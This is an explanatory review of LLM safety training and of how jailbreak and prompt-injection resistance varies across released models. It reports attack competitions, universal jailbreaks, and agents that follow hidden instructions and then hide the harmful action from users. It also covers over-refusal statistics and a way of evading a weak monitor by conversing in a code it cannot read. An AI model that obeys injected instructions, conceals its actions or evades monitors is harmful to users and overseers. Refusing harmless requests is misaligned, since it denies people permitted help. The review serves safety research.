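Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones to the safety data delays the rise in over-refusal. Wang and colleagues rewrote STAR-1's harmful requests into similar harmless ones and added up to 915 of these to the original 1,000 examples. Average over-refusal across two models fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, and reasoning improved by about 1 point, but safety dropped from 94.0% to 90.3%.

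The harmless examples need to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues in harmful training data that set off refusals and builds 248 harmless examples around them. These examples limited over-refusal far better than about 22,000 general Alpaca instructions, which left the models refusing many harmless requests.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* has the broadest comparison of dataset size and of pairing safety examples with harmless ones. Its dataset, LIS, has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes. It is compared with TRIDENT-Edge, which has no harmless examples, and WildJailbreak, which has both kinds. The table gives average rates over six sets of harmful requests, three of them jailbreaks, and over five over-refusal tests.

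| Dataset | Examples | Unsafe, Llama 3.1 | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 | Unsafe, Qwen3.5-9B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak, sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
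| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |

Increasing the paired WildJailbreak data improved both averages on both models, though the safety gain on Qwen was negligible. LIS beat the full WildJailbreak dataset on both averages with less than 1% as many examples, so the models trained on WildJailbreak were well short of the frontier. TRIDENT-Edge made models safer than LIS did, but much more prone to needless refusals. These averages leave out capability, so the comparison covers only two of the three scores.

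Changing the kind of safety data, rather than the amount, can reduce false refusals without reducing safety. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replaced increasing shares of ordinary safety examples with ones in which the model first reflects on whether the request is safe. In Llama-2-7B, false refusals fell steadily as the share rose from 0 to 100%, with no effect on safety or general performance.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety reasoning in a stage between pretraining and post-training. With SFT alone, attacks on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 11.4% of the time, and the model scored 63.7% on usefulness. Adding the earlier stage cut attack success to 5.9% and raised usefulness to 75.0%. Usefulness may have improved simply because the model received more training, but the result shows that SFT alone had not reached the best achievable balance between safety and usefulness.

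### From plain requests to determined attackers

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one wording doesn't necessarily teach it to refuse them in another. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. The researchers didn't test adversarial attacks, and they expected experts to find ways to jailbreak their models.

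Safety data improves resistance to known disguises. After STAR-1 training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 87.6% of the disguised requests in the WildJailbreak test, up from 50.0%. The most effective of Latif and colleagues' 20 rewordings got VibeThinker to comply 58.8% of the time before ESPG and 23.4% after, though the settings may have differed between the two measurements. Both tests used attacks that were fixed in advance.

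A model trained to resist one collection of disguised harmful requests may still answer those in another. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on WildJailbreak gave harmful answers to 1.7% of that dataset's disguised harmful test requests and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. When the LIS researchers trained Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, it gave unsafe answers to 23.3% of the jailbreak prompts in a different collection, S-Eval. The models and judges also differed, so unfamiliar attacks may explain only part of the gap.

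Attacks that adapt to the model are harder still to stop. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, an automated search still succeeded about a third of the time after ordinary SFT on 10,000 safety examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead removes training examples that it links to a loss of safety. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the success rate of an automated search from 47.7% to 37.0%, and of attacks spread over several messages from 43.0% to 36.3%. Scores for knowledge and instruction following did not fall. Removing examples at random brought no such gain against the automated search.

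None of these experiments increases the safety data step by step and lets attackers devise new attacks at each step, so none can show how resistance to new jailbreaks changes with the amount of data. Meta came closest. Over several rounds, human testers looked for prompts that broke its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Meta used what they found in further training. The number of successful prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also rejected about 90% of the prompts that had broken the previous one. Meta refined the model in other ways between rounds, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement. Even at the end, a tester needed only a little over two hours, on average, to find a prompt that worked.

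## Training for helpfulness and harmlessness at once

Helpfulness data and safety data can train a model to respond to the same request in opposite ways. For example, a full answer to a question about burglary looks good to a labeller judging helpfulness but bad to one judging harmlessness. Researchers have tried to handle this conflict by weighting the two goals, limiting harm, merging separately trained models, and changing what training rewards.

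### Opposite preferences

Anthropic's crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in some conversations and for harmfulness in others. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, meaning that it usually gave the higher score to the answer the crowdworkers had rejected.

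Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. The researchers suggest that these models learn to recognise which kind of request they face and then apply the matching standard. Larger models were better at combining the two. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

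The conflict also affected the assistants. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Because a stock reply was enough to score high on harmlessness, training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

Anthropic's way of collecting data added to the problem. Crowdworkers marked the worse of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

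### Adding the rewards together

The simplest way to train for both goals is to add their rewards. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the developer maximises

E[w · r_help(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_safe(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_help and r_safe are the scores from two reward models. Training a separate model for each of several values of w gives a curve of possible compromises.

A weighted sum of helpfulness and harm can miss some compromises between the two, whatever weight it gives to harm. Suppose a developer has three models, each with a helpfulness score out of 10 and a harm rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model answers harmfully. The developer picks the model with the highest value of helpfulness − ν · harm rate, where ν is the weight given to harm.

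| Model | Helpfulness | Harm rate | Score at ν = 10 | Score at ν = 20 | Score at ν = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Each step down the table gives up helpfulness for safety, so none of these models dominates another. But B is not the best choice at any weight on harm. B beats A only at weights above 25, because it gives up 5 points of helpfulness to avoid 0.20 of harm, and it beats C only at weights below 12.5. The developer gets A at any weight up to about 21.4 and C at any higher weight.

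A developer can select B by setting a limit on harm. A maximum harm rate of 0.10 rules out A, and B is more helpful than C. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums partly for this reason. They add that a high enough helpfulness score can hide a serious safety violation, and they recommend firm constraints where safety should take priority.

However, the developer can do better than B without a constraint by randomising between A and C. If a quarter of requests go to A and the rest to C, average helpfulness is 5.5 and the harm rate is 0.09, both better than B's. Language models already choose their answers at random, so a flexible enough model could learn to imitate this mixture. In that case, the developer could use a weighted sum without missing a better combination of average helpfulness and harm rate.

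Averages can be misleading when users try again, though. Suppose A always answers the same 30% of harmful requests, and B the same 10%. Someone who keeps resending each request to the mixture will eventually reach A, and so can get harmful answers to 30% of the requests, compared with 10% from B alone.

### Setting a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built a limit on harm into preference training. For each question, crowdworkers marked every answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

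Ideally, no answer would ever have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't guarantee that for every possible answer. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price of harm. Training looks for

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R(x, y)] + λ · (E[C(x, y)] + d),

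where θ stands for the model's weights. The method alternately updates the weights and the multiplier. While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next updates. When the model is within the limit, λ falls, which leaves more room for improving helpfulness.

Adjusting λ during training doesn't fully solve the problem with weighted sums. Suppose training could choose only among A, B and C, with a limit of 0.10. It would select A whenever λ was below 21.4. A exceeds the limit, so λ would rise until training selected C. C is well within the limit, so λ would then fall, and training would swing between A and C without ever selecting B. In practice, a network changes gradually and can settle somewhere between A and C.

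A high enough fixed penalty on only the harm above the limit makes B score highest. With a penalty of 30, A's excess harm of 0.20 lowers its score by 6 points to 4, while B stays at 5 and C at 4. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, they added new prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous version. GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The table shows the final model's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B.

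| Evaluator | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |
| People | 364 | 238 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings mean that people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Training clearly improved both, but Alpaca was easy to improve. More than half its answers to these prompts were harmful, so it was probably far from the frontier on both goals. The evaluation also compared only the quality of answers and did not test skills such as mathematics.

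The researchers also made a harder comparison, between Safe RLHF and models trained on a weighted sum, R − ν · C, with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still improved the model more.

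This result is a little surprising, because Safe RLHF with a final λ of 3 has the same objective as a weighted sum with ν = 3. The researchers credit the way λ adapts during training, which avoids pushing harmlessness too far. But they tried no fixed weight between 2 and 5, so they may have missed the best fixed weight.

Limiting only the average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, an answer with a cost of −3 cancels one with a cost of 3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change this limit, including HC-RLHF, which requires it to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also take images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF.

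### Merging separately trained models

Weighted sums require a new training run for every compromise. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then average their weights:

θ = λ₁ · θ₁ + λ₂ · θ₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

Here θ₁ was trained to maximise the first reward and θ₂ the second, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed, non-negative shares. A developer can try many shares without further training. Lin and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to reduce the alignment tax, but averaged the models from before and after RLHF.

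The method depends on an assumption about each reward R_k:

R_k(λ₁ · θ₁ + λ₂ · θ₂) ≥ λ₁ · R_k(θ₁) + λ₂ · R_k(θ₂).

The right-hand side is the average reward from randomising between the two models, so the assumption is that merging does at least as well as randomising. If this held for models A and C, a merged model with a quarter of its weight on A would have a helpfulness score of at least 5.5 and a harm rate of at most 0.09. An attacker also could not reach A itself by trying repeatedly, as they could with the random mixture.

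This is not guaranteed for neural networks in general. Rame and colleagues proved that it approximately holds when the rewards are simple quadratic functions of the weights with compatible curvature. They argue this is a reasonable approximation when training has not moved the models far apart.

In their experiments with LLaMA-7B, merged models did better on both rewards than the assumption required. The researchers also compared the merged models with models trained on weighted sums of the rewards, using the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. For news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for accuracy, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for weighted sums. For Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for weighted sums. Merging thus came close to training on weighted sums, which takes more compute, but did not clearly improve the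 trade-off between the two rewards.

These scores came from the reward models used in training, which may overrate models that have learned to exploit errors in those reward models. The language experiments covered summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and helpfulness as an assistant. None of them rewarded harmlessness, so they are only indirect evidence that merging can combine helpfulness with refusals.

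### Several goals without reinforcement learning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, tested harmlessness directly. Their method, MODPO, extends DPO to several goals. It has the same weighted-sum objective as before, but needs no reinforcement learning. The developer first trains a reward model for harmlessness, then trains the language model on pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

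−log σ( (β/w) · Δ − ((1 − w)/w) · [r_safe(x, y₁) − r_safe(x, y₂)] ),

where w is the weight on helpfulness. Δ measures how much training has favoured y₁ over y₂, and equals log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)). With w = 1, the second term disappears and the formula becomes ordinary DPO.

The second term corrects for harm. With ideal training, the model reaches

β · Δ = w · (helpfulness gap) + (1 − w) · (harmlessness gap),

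where each gap is the reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. Suppose y₁ is 2 points more helpful but 4 points less harmless. With w = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model learns to favour y₂ even though the helpfulness labellers chose y₁. With w = 0.8, it is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the model learns to favour y₁.

Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models using six weights, from 0 to 1, to balance the two goals. In one version, two existing reward models supplied the preferences and judged the results. In the other, they trained the models on people's preferences, then used GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness and GPT-4 to judge harmlessness.

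With the artificial preferences, MODPO's curve was at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily discover refusals by trial and error. With real preferences, MODPO had the better curve. Training each model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning.

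In the artificial test, Zhou and colleagues also trained one DPO model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then averaged their weights. MODPO consistently did better than these merged models, and better than DPO trained on both sets of preferences at once. The result suggests that merging sacrifices some performance when the two goals conflict this strongly, though Zhou and colleagues merged DPO models, while Rame and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

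Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic judges for all their comparisons, and did not test mathematical reasoning or longer conversations.

### Conflict in the labels and in the model

All four methods take the preferences as given, but some preferences contradict each other, and no improvement in training can satisfy both. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer ranks above the refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

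A conflict in the model's abilities would instead mean that the model couldn't learn to refuse that question without getting worse at harmless ones. Researchers can look for such a conflict by keeping the labels the same and changing the model. Bai and colleagues' larger reward models handled both sets of preferences much better, so part of the small models' difficulty was limited ability.

Bai and colleagues also found that the conflict did not extend to every skill. Large reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation data judged all three as accurately as models trained on the separate datasets. When the researchers applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, the larger models became slightly better at programming. A conflict over how to answer harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that making a model harmless weakens its other skills.

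Researchers can test how much of the problem comes from the labels by changing the labels and keeping the model the same. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Agreement between crowdworkers was 61.65% on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Researchers who checked a sample of the labels approved fewer than 80% of the overall preferences, but at least 90% of the separate rankings.

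Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. A single choice doesn't show whether a labeller preferred an answer for its usefulness or its safety, and different labellers may weigh the two differently. But Safe RLHF also used a cost model and a changing multiplier, so the difference in labels may explain only part of its advantage.

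*BeaverTails* suggests that the conflict depends on how people are asked for their preferences. Its crowdworkers judged the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with whether an answer was safe. In Anthropic's data, the two kinds of preference came from different conversations with different instructions, and were strongly opposed. The lack of correlation in *BeaverTails* suggests that helpful answers need not be less safe in general, though the two goals may still conflict on particular requests.

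### Teaching the model the rules

Even when labels are consistent, a model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes giving reasoning models the rules directly. OpenAI first trains a model for helpfulness with no safety data. It then adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt and collects answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. Next, it removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a reward model given the policy scores the answers.

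OpenAI used this method for o1 and reports that, compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 resisted more of StrongREJECT's jailbreaks while answering more of XSTest's harmless prompts. This suggests that a model can become more resistant to jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

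Similar methods have worked less well on smaller models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning models as teachers to write policy-based examples for ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught the 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48% to 57%. Scores fell less with better teachers, so much of that loss was avoidable.

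The trained models also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang collected eight answers to each harmful request. Across the eight, many requests that had produced a harmful answer on a single attempt got safe answers more than half the time. The harmful answers tended to come with internal activity closer to the original model's. Choosing the answer whose activity was least like the original's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests. It also reduced usefulness by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though the researchers describe this loss as minimal.

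Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one trained on STAR-1's policy-based examples and the other with SafePath. Both were completely safe when a harmful request appeared directly in a long text, but less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% in the original model to 36.4% with STAR-1 and 41.2% with SafePath. Learning to reason about rules therefore does not by itself prevent a model from applying them too broadly.

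### Rewarding safe and useful answers

Deliberative alignment still taught OpenAI's models to either comply or refuse, and the choice depends heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that looked like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

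For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what training rewarded. Instead of rewarding the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, it scored the answer's safety s and helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and used the product as the reward:

r = h · s.

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. If the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), a harmful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets 0, a flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Averaging the two scores instead would give the harmful answer 0.5 and the refusal 0.55, which is nearly the same reward.

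Multiplying the two scores still leaves some incentive to break the rules. An answer with h = 1 and a mild violation that lowers s to 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the safe explanation. The strength of this incentive therefore depends largely on how much a borderline answer lowers the safety score.

OpenAI tested the change by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They had the same design, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

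The version trained on safe completions was safer than the other version on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. It was slightly more helpful on the harmless and dual-use prompts, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the malicious ones. That last gain is partly due to the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete, suitable alternatives scores up to 3.

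On malicious prompts about illegal activities, however, the new version gave slightly more unsafe answers, though Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less harmful. Across the whole test, the new version's unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. The table also includes the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

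| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is much better evidence than the released models, which differed in many ways. On these measures, changing the reward while holding the amount of safety training fixed made answers more helpful without making them less safe. At least part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety in the model trained to refuse therefore came from its reward rather than its abilities.

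The prompts came from ordinary use, so these results are only weak evidence of how each version would respond to determined attackers. They also don't show how often each version refused harmless requests, because a few flat refusals can have little effect on an average helpfulness score.

A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), tries to make refusals more useful. It adjusts a model's internal activity during answering so that the model still declines harmful requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

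Safe completions can't fully resolve the conflict over dual-use requests. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the fireworks question that o3 had answered, GPT-5 withheld the technical details and pointed the user to safety standards and equipment manuals. That answer is safer if the user is planning harm, but it is less helpful than o3's to a licensed professional who needs the numbers.

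## Comparisons of released models

Several organisations have attacked many released models and compared the results with the models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. Most found that more capable models were slightly harder to jailbreak on average, but the relationship was weak.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that developers' policies forbid. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. When jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

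An expert took about 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness in one leading system and use it to get help with biological misuse. An equally effective attack on another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This is only one pair of systems, and the time depends on who is attacking. The institute credits this kind of progress to a combination of safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, separate monitors that watch conversations live, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. We therefore can't tell from the two times how much of the improvement came from training the model itself.

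The institute's staff also found large differences in how hard it was to jailbreak systems released at about the same time. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could also be far easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests than for biological ones, and general capability can't explain a difference within one model.

Effort explains part of that difference, because some monitors cover only one kind of misuse. The institute also suggests that a topic with few harmless uses is easier to defend without blocking useful work. Biological weapons may be such a topic, whereas many questions about computer security come from people doing ordinary work. Some of the difference may therefore reflect an overlap between harmful and harmless requests.

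The staff thought that more capable models might resist attacks better even without extra defences, but found no strong evidence of this. They plotted resistance to attack against scores on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, and got an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight line fitted to the GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. They concluded that the strength of safeguards depends "mostly" on the effort and resources that developers put into them.

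That judgement is informed, since the institute works with the leading companies on their defences. But the institute gives no figures for what any company spent, and a low R² for capability doesn't show what explains the other 90%. The institute also describes how a stronger model could be easier to attack. If the attacker and the model converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't read, the monitor misses the harmful content. A better monitor would fix this without making the model less capable.

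### The competition behind the figure

The data for the R² came from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that pays people to attack AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every kind of task.

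In the competition's direct attacks, participants tried to talk the agent into breaking its rules, as in an ordinary jailbreak. These attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect prompt injections, which rely on hidden instructions, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

Results on injection are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the two attacks test different skills. Resisting a jailbreak requires a model to recognise that a request is harmful, while resisting an injection requires it to recognise whose instructions count, and the action itself may look innocent. In a scenario from a later competition, the hidden instruction was for an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons would not obviously help it resist that instruction.

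The paper plots models' capability against the success of attacks that had already worked on at least one model. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

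Reusing old attacks may also make newer models look more resistant than they are. Attacks worked best on the models they were designed for. Two models in the follow-up tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so none of the reused attacks were designed for them. Since newer models also tend to be more capable, this could explain part of the link between capability and resistance.

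### Thirteen models are too few

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a competition that covered only indirect prompt injection. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. With 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time.

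A result like this rules out very little. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect of capability and a modest harmful one. A study would need about 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Models from the same company aren't fully independent because they share data and methods, so the number needed is probably higher.

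Comparing models from the same company holds more factors constant. Among Anthropic's models, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable than the older Nova 1 Premier, and attacks on it succeeded less often. Models from different companies could have nearly the same GPQA score but very different attack success rates. This was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both scored around 85%; the attack success rate for Kimi was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

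The attack success rate measures concealment as well as resistance, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the standard for concealment. Opus 4.5 took it in about 2%, and about a quarter of those met the standard. The success rates therefore differ by a factor of 17, while the rates of harmful action differ by a factor of about eight.

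### When skill helps the attacker

An attack on an agent can fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 40 long computer tasks, such as fixing and deploying software. They hid 56 kinds of malicious instruction in files, terminal output and other material that the agents encountered. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a judge model, and 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file.

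They found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which is close to Dziemian and colleagues' figure. But their chart leaves out three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the tasks. The table shows results for all five OpenAI models.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program checks |
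|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

By the judge's count, GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the smaller GPT-5 Nano. It often followed the hidden instructions as if they were a necessary step in the user's task, then finished the task. GPT-5.4 completed the same share of tasks as GPT-5 and was about half as vulnerable according to the judge, though the gap was smaller in the program checks. Models that are equally good at these tasks can therefore differ in how well they resist hidden instructions.

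The link between capability and vulnerability also depends on how attack success is measured. Across the 18 models that were also tested without attacks, the share of tasks completed has a correlation of only 0.07 with the attack success rate according to the judge. With the program checks, the correlation is 0.46, meaning that the checks tended to detect real damage more often from more skilful agents. Without one very vulnerable Gemini model, it falls to 0.34. With so few models, even 0.46 could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a weak agent may try to follow an attacker's instruction and fail to carry it out.

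Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate on the judge's measure, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated earlier successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22% worked again. Some would have failed on a second try in the original setup too, because the attacks were picked for having already succeeded once.

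Changing the prompt affected attack success far more than capability did. On a set of especially effective attacks against five models, adding explicit warnings about injected instructions reduced average success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Much of the original vulnerability was therefore avoidable without changing the models' weights. The warnings also affected how many tasks the models completed under attack, raising the completion rate by 42 percentage points for one Gemini model but lowering it by 17 for Gemma-3-12B.

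### What it costs to break a model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an automated toolkit that recombines parts of known jailbreaks. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. They then estimated how much money an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

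| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably above $14,000 |

The two strongest results differ from Grok's by a factor of at least 240. The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some built from parts anyone could find on public forums within about 15 minutes.

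FAR.AI attributes the gap to differences in investment. Every weakness its researchers found involves a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against each one in their products. This is stronger evidence of under-investment than a low correlation, because it shows that remedies exist. It doesn't prove that Grok's or Gemini's developers could add those defences without drawbacks for users. Four models are also too few to show any trend with capability.

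The $14,000 figure applies to an attacker with little skill who relies on this toolkit. According to FAR.AI, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The result is therefore consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it tested, since a model can withstand cheap automated attacks and still be broken by a specialist in an afternoon.

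More recent results also show large differences between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable public models, had a rate of 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. In a competition later that month covering 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

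### When the attacker is a model too

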